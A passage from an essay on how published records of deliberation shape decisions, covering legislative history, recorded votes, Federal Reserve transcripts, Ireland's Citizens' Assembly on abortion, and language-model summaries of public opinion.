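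The usual reply is that most legislators cannot study every bill closely, so they depend on colleagues who have. Robert Katzmann, a federal appeals judge, argued in *Judging Statutes* (2014) that courts should consider the materials members use, especially committee reports and statements by the members managing a bill. A committee report explains a bill section by section, usually before the full chamber votes, and members who disagree can have their objections printed with it. For a 2013 article, Abbe Gluck and Lisa Bressman surveyed 137 congressional staff members who helped draft laws. Most considered legislative history the most important guide to a statute after its text, and they trusted committee reports much more than ordinary floor speeches.

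Textualists doubt that even committee reports reflect what legislators think. In 1982 Senator William Armstrong asked Bob Dole, who chaired the Senate Finance Committee, whether he had read its report on a tax bill. "It is not a bestseller, but I am working on it," Dole replied. He also said he hadn't written it. Scalia, then an appeals judge, quoted the exchange in 1985 to show why courts should not treat such reports as the law.

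Dole's answer is a good reason to doubt that a report reveals what a hundred senators were thinking. But a court can ask the narrower question of what members were told before they voted and whether anyone could object. Sheldon's statement passes this test because he answered in front of members who could press him further, and he didn't change his position before the bill passed. The Graham and Kyl exchange fails it because Levin could not reply to an exchange he had not heard.

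### Speaking for the judges

When courts use legislative debates to interpret laws, legislators have a reason to make statements aimed at judges. Scalia thought senators on both sides of the *Hamdan* dispute, who knew the case was pending, had made statements "crafted solely for use in the briefs". If he was right, Levin's statements also deserved little weight, although Levin made his position known before the Act passed.

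British politicians saw the same danger after *Pepper v Hart*. In January 1993 a member of Parliament asked what guidance ministers had received about the ruling. According to Hansard, the Attorney General cited the convention that the government's legal advice is confidential. That December Lord Renton asked for confirmation that ministers' speeches do not amend or interpret legislation. Hansard records that the Lord Advocate, one of the government's legal officers, assured him that the law is still the text. But the ruling affected how ministers expressed themselves, and some were concerned that the officials who draft bills would have to draft the speeches too.

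More careful speeches may be an improvement, since a minister who expects a judge to read an answer has a reason to get it right. But a minister might also use a speech to give the law a meaning that Parliament would have refused to put in the text. Steyn's proposal would remove most of that temptation, because courts could use a minister's words only against the government. Under such a rule, courts could not have used Graham and Kyl's colloquy, because it supported the government's side.

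### What a recorded vote adds

A recorded vote shows what each member did, but not why. Legislators can keep reinterpreting their speeches, but they can't change how they voted. In October 2002 Senator Hillary Clinton voted to authorize force against Iraq, and said in her speech that she was not voting for a new doctrine of pre-emptive war. When she ran for president in 2008, Barack Obama's supporters held the vote against her, and her careful speech did little to protect her.

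For most of the twentieth century, members of the US House of Representatives could vote on many important questions without having their names recorded. The House recorded many final votes on bills, but it considered amendments in a procedure called the Committee of the Whole, where members called out their votes, stood up to be counted or filed past colleagues who counted them without taking names. A member could therefore help to gut a bill anonymously and then publicly vote for it. The Legislative Reorganization Act of 1970 let twenty members demand a count with names. In March 1971, the House voted by 217 to 203 to stop funding a supersonic airliner that it had supported in an unrecorded vote the year before. Reformers took this as proof that publicity changed how members voted, though the project had also become less popular in the meantime.

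James D'Angelo and Brent Ranalli argued in *The Dark Side of Sunlight* (2019) that lobbyists benefited most from the reform. Few citizens follow votes on amendments, but a company that has donated to a member's campaign wants to know whether the member kept a promise. The secret ballot protects voters from bribery and threats because nobody can check how they voted, and D'Angelo and Ranalli think secrecy can protect legislators in the same way. They point out that lobbying grew enormously after the reform. Recorded votes in the House rose from 177 in 1969 to 834 in 1978, and members increasingly proposed amendments just to force their opponents to cast embarrassing votes.

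The timing fits, but a lot else changed in those years. The federal government was regulating far more of the economy, which gave companies new reasons to lobby, and electronic voting made recorded votes much quicker from 1973. The Senate did not use the Committee of the Whole for ordinary bills and already recorded many votes on amendments, yet lobbying and party conflict grew there too. Organized groups had also found a way around the old secrecy. During debate on the Civil Rights Act of 1964, supporters sat in the gallery and noted how members voted as they filed past. Corporate lobbyists could have done the same, but people at home could not, so unrecorded votes hid more from the public than from lobbyists.

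There is also some evidence that voters benefit. Brandice Canes-Wrone, David Brady and John Cogan compared House members' voting records with their election results from 1956 to 1996. Members who voted more consistently with their party's extreme lost support, even in safe seats. Most voters had probably never looked up a vote, but an opponent or a newspaper could do it for them. The study does not settle the argument about 1970, because the lobbyists could also have benefited.

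Party leaders may have gained the most when the upper house of the Swiss parliament began publishing individual votes in 2014. Christine Benesch, Monika Bütler and Katharina Hofer used video recordings to work out how members had voted before the change, and found that members broke with their parties less often once their votes were published.

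## Minutes and transcripts at the Federal Reserve

Publishing a discussion might change what people say, much as publishing votes seems to have changed how members of the Swiss upper house voted. Some of the best evidence comes from the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank. In October 1993, members of its interest-rate committee learned that staff had been keeping nearly word-for-word records of their meetings. From then on they expected the public to read whatever they said, so economists can compare how they spoke before and after.

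### What the committee publishes

The Federal Open Market Committee sets a target for the rate at which US banks lend to each other overnight, which affects what everyone else pays to borrow. Seven of its 19 members are governors in Washington, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. The other twelve run the regional Federal Reserve banks. All 19 join the discussion, but only twelve vote at any one meeting: the governors, the head of the New York bank, and four other regional heads in rotation.

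The Fed issues a statement at the end of a rate-setting meeting and minutes three weeks after the decision, according to the Federal Reserve's *Meeting calendars, statements, and minutes (2021-2027)*. It releases transcripts a year's worth at a time, after a little more than five years.

| Record | Who writes it | What it shows of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The committee, from staff drafts | The vote, with the names of those who dissented |
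| Minutes | Staff; the committee approves the text | Arguments without names ("several participants"), and the dissenters' reasons |
| Transcript | Staff, from a recording | What each person said, with light editing |

The committee answers to Congress, which questions the chair twice a year and could rewrite the laws that give the Fed its powers. No court reviews whether the committee chose the right rate, so a builder who goes bankrupt after a rate rise can use the minutes and transcripts to criticize the committee or lobby Congress, but not to get the decision reversed.

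### The copies that staff had kept

Fed staff began taping the meetings in the mid-1970s to help them write the minutes. They transcribed each tape nearly verbatim and recorded over it after publishing the minutes. The staff filed a copy of every transcript, though most committee members believed that only the minutes survived.

Henry Gonzalez, who chaired the House Banking Committee, was angry about the Fed's secrecy and about leaks of sensitive information to the markets. In October 1993 his committee held two hearings with Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chair, and some of his colleagues. Most of them learned about the archive of transcripts during a conference call on 15 October, while they were preparing for the second hearing. Greenspan was evasive with Congress at first. He argued that members needed to be able to try out half-formed ideas, and that the record would become "a sterile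 set of bland pronouncements" if they expected it to be published. Under growing pressure, the Fed soon agreed to release the old transcripts after five years. In February 1995 it formally extended the policy to future meetings, though members had expected this since late 1993.

Economists call such an event a natural experiment, because outside circumstances changed the rules for one group at a known date, much as a researcher might in a laboratory. The committee had not sought publicity out of unhappiness with its discussions, and few members saw the change coming. Until October 1993 they spoke believing that no outsider would ever read their words, whereas the opinions, memos and speeches in the earlier cases were meant for an audience.

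### How to measure five million words

Economists distinguish two effects that publicity might have, discipline and conformity. Discipline means that members prepare better because outsiders can see who did the work. Conformity means that they avoid standing out for fear of being the only one on record with a mistaken view. Both effects should be stronger in members who still have a reputation to make. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, once said that a young president with a family to feed tends to oppose the governors more mildly.

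Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, looked for both effects in the transcripts of Greenspan's 149 meetings as chair, which contain about 5.5 million words. They concentrated on two parts of each meeting. In the economy round, members presented views they had spent weeks preparing. In the policy round, Greenspan proposed an interest rate, and the other members had to improvise more in their responses.

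The three economists used an algorithm called a topic model to find out what each speaker was talking about. Without a preset list of subjects, the algorithm searches for groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each speech belongs to each group. The economists set the number of groups at 40, and most were easy to label with a subject such as inflation, trade or commodity prices.

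A word can belong to several topics with different probabilities. Suppose "price" makes up 5 per cent of the words in the inflation topic and 1 per cent of those in the trade topic. If a speech is 70 per cent about inflation and 30 per cent about trade, the expected share of "price" in its words is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8 per cent. The algorithm starts with the words people used and finds the topics and shares that best explain them.

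To measure disagreement, Hansen and colleagues relied on earlier work by the economist Ellen Meade, who had read the policy rounds from 1989 to 1997 and recorded whether each speaker agreed with Greenspan's proposal or wanted a higher or lower rate. The committee's votes were nearly always unanimous or close to it, but Meade found much more disagreement in what members said. Hansen and colleagues then worked out which topics best predicted this disagreement and used them to estimate how likely it was that a given speaker disagreed.

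### Better prepared and less talkative

After 1993 the policy round became more like a series of speeches. The average member spoke 30 per cent more words in 16 per cent fewer statements, and asked 29 per cent fewer questions. Members used 45 per cent more numbers in the policy round and 53 per cent more in the economy round.

Publicity may not have caused all of this. The economy was changing, monetary economics was becoming more technical everywhere, and after 1993 the Fed began lightly editing the transcripts, which may have removed some short interjections. In February 1994 it also began announcing its rate decisions in a statement (Rugaber 2026, *Warsh's gamble*).

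Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members with more experienced ones, measuring experience by years spent working at the Fed. Suppose a newcomer and a veteran each used eight numbers per meeting before 1993, and afterwards the newcomer used fourteen and the veteran ten. A change in the economy or in intellectual fashion could explain why both used at least two more. The newcomer's additional increase of four is better evidence of an effect of publicity, because newcomers have more to prove. The economists applied this comparison to the 19 people who were on the committee when the archive came to light, over the four years before and after.

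The table gives the extra change among newcomers relative to colleagues with 20 more years of experience, as a percentage of the average before November 1993.

| Measure | Economy round | Policy round |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers used | +48% | +78% |
| Share of speech about data | +24% | No clear difference |
| Separate statements | No clear difference | −34% |
| Questions asked | No clear difference | −52% |
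| Overlap with colleagues' topics | −7% | +6% |
| Estimated chance of agreeing with Greenspan | Not measured | +3.5% |

In the economy round, newcomers cited more data and raised subjects that their colleagues had not, as one would expect if they were better prepared. In the policy round, they spoke less often, asked fewer questions and kept closer to everyone else's topics. Greenspan's warning of blandness fits their behavior in the policy round much better than in the economy round.

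The evidence that publicity suppressed disagreement is weaker. Newcomers' estimated chance of agreeing with Greenspan rose by only about three percentage points relative to veterans, and the result was no longer statistically significant when Hansen and colleagues used 70 topics instead of 40. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), by Meade and the political scientist David Stasavage, was the first study to use the 1993 disclosure in this way. It found a clearer effect, with members voicing less dissent from Greenspan's proposals afterwards. But it compared the whole committee before and after, so a change in the economy that gave members less to disagree about could have produced the same result. When Hansen and colleagues applied their comparison of newcomers and veterans to the voiced-dissent data, newcomers dissented less, but the difference was small enough to be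 due to chance.

### Which effect was stronger

Better preparation makes a member's remarks more informative, and conformity makes them less so. To judge the net effect, Hansen and colleagues measured influence much as search engines rank web pages. Just as a page ranks highly if other highly ranked pages link to it, a committee member scores highly if other influential members later talk about the same topics.

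They looked at how what a member said in the economy round influenced what others said in the policy round of the same meeting, and how what a member said in one meeting's policy round influenced what others said in the next. Newcomers gained influence relative to veterans on both measures. Within meetings the gain was 2 to 7 per cent, depending on how they measured the overlap between topics. Across meetings it was 1 to 6 per cent for influence on the committee as a whole and 2 to 12 per cent for influence on Greenspan, who in practice decided the rate. The three economists concluded that discipline was probably the stronger effect.

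This conclusion is less secure than the finding that discussion changed, because the influence score measures whether a topic came up again, not whether anyone was persuaded. If a nervous newcomer mentions only subjects that already interest Greenspan, and Greenspan raises them again six weeks later, the newcomer will seem to have influenced him. Newcomers' policy speeches had moved closer to those of their colleagues, so conformity could explain part of the gain across meetings. Conformity is less likely to explain the gain within meetings, since newcomers became more distinctive in the economy round, but the evidence that they influenced Greenspan within meetings was weak.

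As a check, the economists repeated the analysis as if the disclosure had happened in October 1990, using only meetings held before the real disclosure. They found almost no significant effects, which supports their method. Newcomers' use of numbers in the economy round rose by 48 per cent after the imaginary disclosure, as much as after the real one, but the rise was not statistically significant and the economists treat it as noise. Even so, the real increase in the economy round deserves less confidence than the one in the policy round, where newcomers' use of numbers fell after the imaginary disclosure. Newcomers' questions in the policy round fell by 24 per cent after the imaginary disclosure, which was less than half the real drop and also not statistically significant.

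Comparing newcomers with veterans also misses any effect that publicity had on both equally, such as making all 19 members more guarded. Some of the frank talk may have moved outside the meetings. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996, recalled that Greenspan visited each governor before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning, and no transcript covers those conversations. Such visits are unlikely to explain the results, which became stronger when the economists left out the governors other than Greenspan. Hansen and colleagues do not claim that interest-rate decisions improved after 1993.

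### What the 2008 transcripts revealed

On 16 September 2008, the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the committee voted unanimously to leave its rate at 2 per cent. Its statement described weak growth and inflation as serious concerns. The minutes came out on 7 October and summarized the discussion without naming the speakers. The next day the Fed cut the rate by half a point in an emergency action with other central banks.

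The Fed released the transcript in February 2014, and outsiders could see who had said what. Eric Rosengren, the president of the Boston Fed, had no vote that year but had argued for an immediate rate cut. Thomas Hoenig of Kansas City and James Bullard of St. Louis had approved of letting Lehman fail, because they thought investors were coming to rely on rescues. Kevin Warsh, then a governor, had said he was "still not ready to relinquish my concerns on the inflation front".

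The unanimous vote did not reflect Rosengren's disagreement because he could not vote. His remarks show that someone with the same briefings as the others thought the case for a cut was already strong, so criticism of the decision does not rest only on hindsight. The approving remarks about Lehman bear on the dispute over why the Fed did not save the bank. Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chair, later said that it had lacked the legal authority to do so. The economist Laurence Ball argued in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2018) that the Fed could have lent lawfully and held back for other reasons. Hoenig and Bullard's approval shows that such reasons had support inside the Fed, but it doesn't show why the Fed held back, because neither man had made the decision.

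Bernanke had left office three weeks before the release, so Congress could no longer question him as chair. The delay mattered less for Warsh, who had resigned in 2011 but wanted to return. Critics quoted his remark about inflation when President Trump considered him for chair in 2017.

### Warsh's advice to the Bank of England

In March 2014, a month after those transcripts appeared, the British MP Andrew Tyrie asked members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee why, unlike the Fed, they did not publish transcripts. The Bank confirmed that it recorded the meetings to help staff write accurate minutes and deleted the recordings once the minutes were published. In April it asked Warsh to review the practice, as it announced in *Transcripts of Monetary Policy Committee meetings* (2014).

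Warsh (2014), in *Transparency and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee*, noted that this closely resembled the events of 1993. He listened to some of the recordings and interviewed the committee's current members and everyone who had served since 2007. In his view, a central bank's openness should serve four purposes: good decisions, clear communication, accountability and an accurate history. These conflict if the bank pursues them all at once, but it can explain a decision the same day and wait years to publish what each person said.

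The British committee met over two days. Warsh found that on the first day its members asked questions, tested explanations and dropped those that failed. On the second day they took turns to say how they would vote and why. He proposed that the Bank publish transcripts of the second day after five to ten years. He proposed not recording or transcribing the first day, because he feared that members who expected publication would stop thinking aloud. To compensate, he wanted the minutes to cover the first day's arguments in more detail. He also wanted the Bank to announce its reasons and each member's vote right after every meeting, and to hold eight meetings a year instead of twelve.

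The Bank accepted most of this. It chose to publish transcripts after eight years, with the first due in March 2023, and promised that from August 2015 it would publish its minutes on the same day as the decision, according to The Independent. On an LSE blog, the political scientist Cheryl Schonhardt-Bailey welcomed the review as a rare methodical case for limiting openness. Hansen and colleagues thought the division between the two days fitted their own findings. Publicity should encourage members to prepare their second-day speeches well, and it cannot stifle the first day's debate because nobody records it.

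The drawback is that the Bank keeps its members' prepared explanations and discards the discussion in which they may have changed their minds. The second-day speeches are a good source for the reasons that justify a vote, but the only source for which arguments persuaded members the day before is the minutes, whose text members agree line by line. A recording sealed for thirty years would have given members almost as much freedom and let historians check the minutes. Warsh included an accurate history among his four purposes, but his proposal gives up some of that accuracy to protect the quality of the debate.

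### Warsh as chair of the Fed

Warsh became chair of the Fed in May 2026. At his first meeting as chair, in June, the committee cut its statement to 132 words from 341 in April, as Fortune (2026) reported. The new statement left out forward guidance, or any indication of what the committee expects to do next. According to Axios' *The Warsh Fed's new approach* (2026), it also dropped detailed descriptions of how the committee was interpreting new economic data.

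Warsh thinks that investors have come to depend on the Fed's hints, and that policymakers who signal a decision in advance later feel bound by it. He would also like to learn from market prices, which is difficult if they mostly reflect what the Fed has just said. In July he told reporters that the committee wanted "an unfiltered message from markets", according to Kitco's *Market participants are learning to play the ball, not the referee* (2026).

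His argument is strongest against forward guidance, which concerns decisions the committee has not yet made. Congress can hold the Fed to account for its June decision without knowing what it plans for September. The case for leaving out the committee's reading of the data is weaker, because that reading is part of the reason for the decision it has just made. Warsh himself criticized the Bank of England in 2014 for usually publishing only the result when it left its rate alone, pointing out that doing nothing is also a decision.

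Don Kohn, a former vice-chair of the Fed, accepts that the new chair may review its practices, but he says in American Banker's *Talk less, smile more* that complete opacity about how the Fed reacts to data is "not conducive to accountability". Other critics worry about the economic effects. Krishna Guha, a former head of communications at the New York Fed, blamed a jump in bond yields partly on Warsh's failure to discuss the Fed's strategy at a press conference, according to the Miami Herald. Rugaber quotes an analyst who expects that reduced guidance will make markets more volatile and raise mortgage rates by perhaps a quarter of a point.

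The shorter statement has not hidden disagreement about the rate itself. In July the committee voted nine to three to leave it between 3.5 and 3.75 per cent, and Beth Hammack, Neel Kashkari and Lorie Logan dissented in favour of a quarter-point rise. Warsh said he had asked for "a good family fight" and got one. At its next meeting, seven weeks later, the committee adopted the quarter-point rise the dissenters had wanted, its first increase since 2023. It is unclear whether the dissenters persuaded anyone, since members also had two more months of data on inflation, which reached 3.7 per cent in September.

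In June Warsh also announced five task forces to review how the Fed works, with recommendations due by the end of the year. *Academics and CEOs dominate Fed advisory boards* (Halaschak, 2026) describes their membership. The communications review covers press conferences, economic projections, minutes and transcripts, and Warsh declined to say which he wanted to change, according to American Banker's *We have a task force for that*. On 1 December 2026 the investor site aktiencheck.de reported in *Fed unter Warsh* (2026) that the review was still under way.

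On 12 November the Fed published a calendar for 2027 that keeps eight meetings but reserves the one on 26 and 27 October for long-term strategy. The committee will not vote on interest rates at that meeting or issue a statement after it, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Fed sẽ không bỏ phiếu về lãi suất*. Warsh expects to hold two such meetings in 2028, which would leave six with a vote. He says the timing and agenda of meetings affect the quality of the discussion and so the wisdom of the decisions.

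Fewer votes give members more data to consider before each one. Kelty reports in *Silence by Trump's Fed chief risks rattling markets* that Fed officials largely seem to support the change. William English, who once directed the Fed's monetary affairs division, objected to combining fewer votes with shorter explanations. He argued that a committee that meets very often can say little because its next decision will soon show what it thinks, but that people need more explanation when decisions are further apart.

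A meeting without a vote also produces no dissents. The strategy sessions resemble the first day of the Bank of England's old meetings, when members explored questions before anyone had to take a position. Warsh advised the Bank not to record those discussions. If the Fed did the same with its strategy sessions, later readers would have no transcript of the meetings at which it settled its general approach. The Fed has announced no such plan, but it usually publishes minutes three weeks after the date of the policy decision, and a strategy meeting will not include a policy decision.

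Robert Hetzel, a former economist at the Richmond Fed, wants the Fed to release transcripts earlier. Under the present delay, the public will not read what Warsh told his colleagues in June 2026 until about 2032, after his four-year term as chair ends in 2030. A delay of two or three years would let Congress question a chair about the transcripts while he could still lose the job. It would also give members more reason to be careful in front of their colleagues. We don't know how much more, because the evidence from 1993 comes from a single change, from expected secrecy to a five-year delay.

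## Ireland's Citizens' Assembly on abortion and its report

Congress can question a Fed chair in office and the Senate can refuse him another term, but members of a citizens' assembly have no job to lose and return to private life after they vote. Between November 2016 and April 2017, 99 members of the Irish public met to consider Ireland's constitutional restrictions on abortion. Politicians then used their report, and the papers and transcripts published with it, to prepare the 2018 referendum that removed those restrictions.

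### Who the members were and what they heard

Irish voters added the Eighth Amendment to their constitution in 1983. It created Article 40.3.3, in which the state acknowledged "the right to life of the unborn" with due regard to the mother's equal right to life (quoted in Carolan, 2017, *Considering the First Phase of Ireland's Citizen Assembly*). Doctors could lawfully end a pregnancy only to save the woman's life. In 2016 the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, approved an assembly with no politicians as members to consider the amendment and four other topics, including climate change and the ageing population.

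Mary Laffoy, the Supreme Court judge who chaired the assembly, explained its work to a parliamentary committee in September 2017, in evidence published by the Oireachtas (2017). The polling company Red C had recruited the 99 members and their substitutes to match the adult population in age, gender, social class and region. Laffoy chose the speakers with help from an expert advisory group. She wanted people who would give members facts without taking sides, except in the session on ethics, where she invited one perspective from each side.

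Members heard from 25 experts on subjects such as Irish abortion law, rape, foetal abnormalities and the experience of women who travelled to Britain for abortions. On the fourth weekend they listened to recordings of six women whom the amendment had affected, then questioned 17 advocacy and representative groups. The public sent more than 13,500 submissions, according to the Citizens' Assembly's *Random Sample of Submissions Received on the Eighth Amendment of the Constitution*. The assembly's staff put them online and gave members a random sample of 300 to read.

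### Four ballots

Members spent the fifth weekend deciding what to vote on and then voting. Laffoy had circulated draft ballot papers before Easter. Members discussed each draft privately at their tables, asked questions and proposed changes in public session, and voted in secret. A former returning officer, an official who runs elections, oversaw the count. The result of each ballot determined what members voted on next. The Citizens' Assembly (2017) published these results.

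| Ballot | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Should the constitution keep Article 40.3.3 in full? | No, by 79 to 12 |
| 2 | Should it delete the article, or replace or amend it? | Replace or amend, by 50 to 39 |
| 3 | Should the new text authorize the Oireachtas to make abortion law, or deal with abortion directly? | Authorize the Oireachtas, by 51 to 38 |
| 4B | For which of 13 reasons should abortion be lawful, and until what stage of pregnancy? | Majorities for all 13 |

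On the last ballot, 99 per cent supported abortion when there was a real and substantial physical risk to the woman's life, 89 per cent after rape and 72 per cent for socio-economic reasons. The thirteenth option, abortion without any restriction as to reason, had 64 per cent support.

Some unofficial figures are lower. newDemocracy's *Citizens' Assembly abortion voting more nuanced than it first appeared* (2017) gives 87 per cent for a serious risk to the woman's physical health, compared with the official 93 per cent, probably because the official percentages leave out members who ticked "Prefer not to state an opinion". If so, members answered the question about abortion without restriction as follows.

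| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Never lawful | 36% |
| Lawful up to 12 weeks | 31% |
| Lawful up to 22 weeks | 28% |
| Lawful with no time limit | 5% |

"Never" was the most common answer, although nearly two-thirds of members wanted abortion without restriction to be lawful at some stage. None of the time limits won a majority by itself, but members who preferred 22 weeks would presumably have accepted 12 weeks over a complete ban. On that assumption, 64 per cent would have supported a 12-week limit and only 33 per cent a 22-week limit.

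### What the report contained

Laffoy sent the report to the Oireachtas in June 2017. She wanted it to be a "clear, complete and accurate record", according to Newstalk's *Citizens Assembly report on Eighth Amendment delivered to government*. The 83-page report (Donegal Woman, 2017) explained how Red C recruited the members, how Laffoy chose the speakers and how the ballots were developed. An appendix of almost 1,000 pages reproduced the speakers' papers and transcripts of the six women's recordings. Anyone can also read the public debate about the wording of the ballots in the Citizens' Assembly's *Transcript of Final Weekend* (2017).

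On the final afternoon, 74 members wrote comments about wider policy. Laffoy drew five further recommendations from them, including better sex education and the same standard of obstetric care throughout the country. TheJournal.ie reported that she left out two proposals, on decriminalizing abortion and recognizing women's reproductive rights, because she found no consensus for them. The report prints all 74 comments word for word, so readers can judge whether she was right to leave the two proposals out.

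Laffoy had promised to include "dissenting voices", according to the Irish Examiner's *Citizens Assembly makes historic call to legisltate for abortion*. The vote counts show how many members disagreed with each recommendation, and some comments show what individuals thought. But the 12 members who wanted to keep Article 40.3.3 did not write a joint dissent explaining why they disagreed with the other 79.

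Nobody published transcripts of the table conversations either, in which members may have changed one another's minds. As with a jury that meets the *Taxquet* standard, outsiders can study the evidence and the questions put to the members but cannot learn why most of them voted as they did. Laffoy told the committee that every member had gone through "a thorough and rational thought process", but the record is not enough to confirm this.

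### From the report to the referendum

The parliamentary committee published its report in December 2017. It agreed that Article 40.3.3 should go but recommended deleting it without a replacement, the option preferred by 39 of the 89 Citizens' Assembly members who voted on the second ballot. The Assembly majority's alternative would have given the Oireachtas "exclusive power" over abortion law, in the words of *Revised Ballot Paper 3*. Lawyers had warned the committee that this might prevent courts from reviewing abortion laws.

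The committee also recommended allowing abortion without restriction up to 12 weeks. It thought a special rule for rape would force victims to prove what had happened to them, and it knew that women were already buying abortion pills online and taking them without medical supervision. It rejected socio-economic circumstances and foetal abnormalities that were unlikely to be fatal as grounds for abortion, although the assembly had approved both.

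The government then moved back towards the assembly's position on the constitution. It asked voters to replace the article with one sentence: "Provision may be made by law for the regulation of termination of pregnancy." The sentence authorized the Oireachtas to legislate, as the assembly wanted, but did not make that power exclusive. In May 2018, 66.4 per cent voted in favour. A law allowing abortion without restriction up to 12 weeks took effect the following January.

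The assembly's influence on the committee is well documented, because the committee went through the assembly's recommendations and explained several of its departures from them. The assembly's influence on voters is much less certain, since most voters in an exit poll for the national broadcaster RTÉ said they had not changed their minds about abortion in the previous five years. The assembly may have mattered more by persuading politicians that they could safely hold a referendum on a 12-week limit.

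### Why an assembly depends on its record

Outsiders who want to examine a citizens' assembly's work have little to question except its report and the material published with it. An assembly usually considers a question once. Its members never faced an election, nobody can dismiss them for giving bad advice, and they will not have to apply their reasoning to the next case. Courts continue to sit after a poor judgment, which a higher court may reverse, and lawyers in later cases can hold the judges to the reasons they gave. Laffoy could answer the committee's questions about the assembly's procedure, but she could not speak for 99 people who had voted in secret.

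An assembly may need as thorough a record as a court, even though it only gives advice. Laffoy stressed that the members had made recommendations and could not take over the role of elected politicians. But politicians may cite an assembly's advice as the considered view of ordinary people, which makes it awkward to reject. In Bovens's terms, no forum can impose consequences on the members, but voters can impose them on the politicians who follow or ignore the advice. To do that fairly, voters need to know how good the advice was.

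### Complaints about balance and selection

The Society for the Protection of Unborn Children, a British anti-abortion campaign group, called the assembly flawed in *Citizens' Assembly recommends unrestricted abortion in Ireland*. Laffoy defended the process before the parliamentary committee as "fair, balanced, impartial", according to Duffy's *'Fair, balanced, impartial': Chair defends Citizens' Assembly at Oireachtas abortion committee*.

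Critics could use the record to test some of their suspicions. A critic might have suspected the organizers of choosing the options on the last ballot to get a liberal result, because those options went much further than existing Irish law. The Citizens' Assembly's *Draft Full Ballot Paper* lists eight reasons for abortion in its version of this ballot, and the Assembly's *Revised Ballot Paper 4B* lists 13. TheJournal.ie reported during the weekend that the members themselves had asked for socio-economic reasons, and for questions about any "risk" to the woman as well as a "serious risk". The transcript shows the discussion behind these changes.

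Balance among the speakers is harder to check. Critics can read every paper and search the published submissions for groups that Laffoy did not invite. She admitted that many had wanted to speak, and said she had considered the relevance and originality of their submissions and the balance between the two sides. But the record cannot show how members would have voted after hearing different experts.

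The most serious failure in recruitment happened after the abortion votes and did not affect them. In early 2018 it emerged that a Red C recruiter had found seven new members through acquaintances instead of at random. The assembly removed the seven, who had attended its January meeting about referendums. The Citizens' Assembly's *Final Report on Manner in which Referenda are Held* has a chapter on the episode. It showed that unless somebody checks, outsiders have to trust a polling company's own account of how it recruits door to door.

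Even honest recruitment can produce an unrepresentative assembly, because people of the same age and class disagree about abortion. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, asked 1,151 people in the UK which of two imaginary members would better represent them. Respondents cared more about sharing a member's party than about any demographic trait. When the assembly was about climate change and the profiles omitted party, respondents cared most about sharing the member's level of concern about the climate.

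The researchers then treated their respondents as a pool of volunteers and drew simulated assemblies from it. Assemblies drawn with demographic quotas matched the pool's views on climate no better than simple random samples did, even when a quota for party was added. Using quotas for climate concern produced a much closer match. If the same is true of abortion, Red C's quotas gave little assurance that members began with a typical spread of opinions about it. A survey of members before their first meeting could have tested this, but the ballots show only what they thought after five weekends of evidence and discussion.

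### Making politicians answer an assembly

The Irish government had promised to respond in parliament to each of the assembly's recommendations, but the members had no formal chance to comment on the response. France gave the members of its climate convention that chance. Starting in October 2019, 150 people chosen by lot worked out how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030 in a socially fair way. President Emmanuel Macron promised to submit their proposals "without filter" to parliament, a referendum or the ministries responsible. The members presented 149 proposals in June 2020, and Macron rejected three outright.

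Ministers later weakened or dropped many of the other proposals. In February 2021 the members met again and graded the government's response, giving it an average of 3.3 out of ten for how it had treated their proposals and 2.5 for how far its decisions would bring France towards the climate target. Having written the proposals, they were well placed to notice when a minister claimed to have adopted one while removing most of its effect. But their grades did not bind the government, and the climate law parliament passed that summer fell well short of the convention's proposals.

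Belgium's German-speaking community, with fewer than 80,000 inhabitants, has a permanent system of citizens' assemblies based on a 2019 decree. A council of 24 citizens chooses topics, and for each topic a separate assembly of 25 to 50 people drawn by lot makes recommendations. The assembly's members present these to a committee of the regional parliament at a public meeting. The committee and the responsible minister must then state whether and how they will carry out each recommendation, and give specific reasons for rejecting any. They discuss the reply with the assembly's members at a second public meeting and review progress at a later one.

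The Belgian politicians can still reject every recommendation, so the decree gives the assembly no more power to decide than the French convention had. The decree's advantage is that politicians must give reasons as well as a response, so members have something to dispute, as the baker did with the planning committee's notice. The permanent council also follows up on recommendations after the assembly that made them has dispersed. In effect, citizens become the forum to which politicians must explain themselves, though only voters can impose a consequence. A national parliament handling many more proposals might struggle to give each one this much attention, or might reply with standard phrases.

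### Summaries written by language models

Laffoy could read 74 comments and turn them into five recommendations, but her staff could not expect the members to read 13,500 submissions. A large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to generate text, can summarize thousands of comments in minutes, so an assembly could use one to draft the part of its record that tells politicians what people said. Commenters would then depend on the model's summary to represent their views fairly.

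In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the Habermas Machine, a system for small groups named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a group of about five people in Britain wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements for the whole group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system chose the statement with the best combined ranking. Members criticized it in writing, and the system revised it in response.

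Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided after the process. The revised statements incorporated criticisms from the minority instead of only restating the majority view. The system's greatest strength as a way of writing a record may be that people could object to a statement in the second round, before it became final.

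Politicians who want to summarize thousands of comments may skip that round. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested summaries made in a single step. The researchers asked 3,000 Americans for their opinions, with 300 people answering each of ten questions on subjects such as tipping, health insurance and refugees. Five language models turned varying numbers of these opinions into 750 summaries. Six new participants assessed each summary, producing 4,500 annotations. Each participant first wrote their own opinion, then rated from one to five how well the summary reflected it. They also rated how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it.

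Zhu and colleagues used most of these annotations to train a smaller model to predict people's ratings, then used it to score summaries by 18 language models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores differed little, from 0.55 for the weakest model to 0.62 for the strongest, or roughly 3.4 to 4 out of five on the original scale. Summaries improved as the models received more opinions, but stopped improving after about 100.

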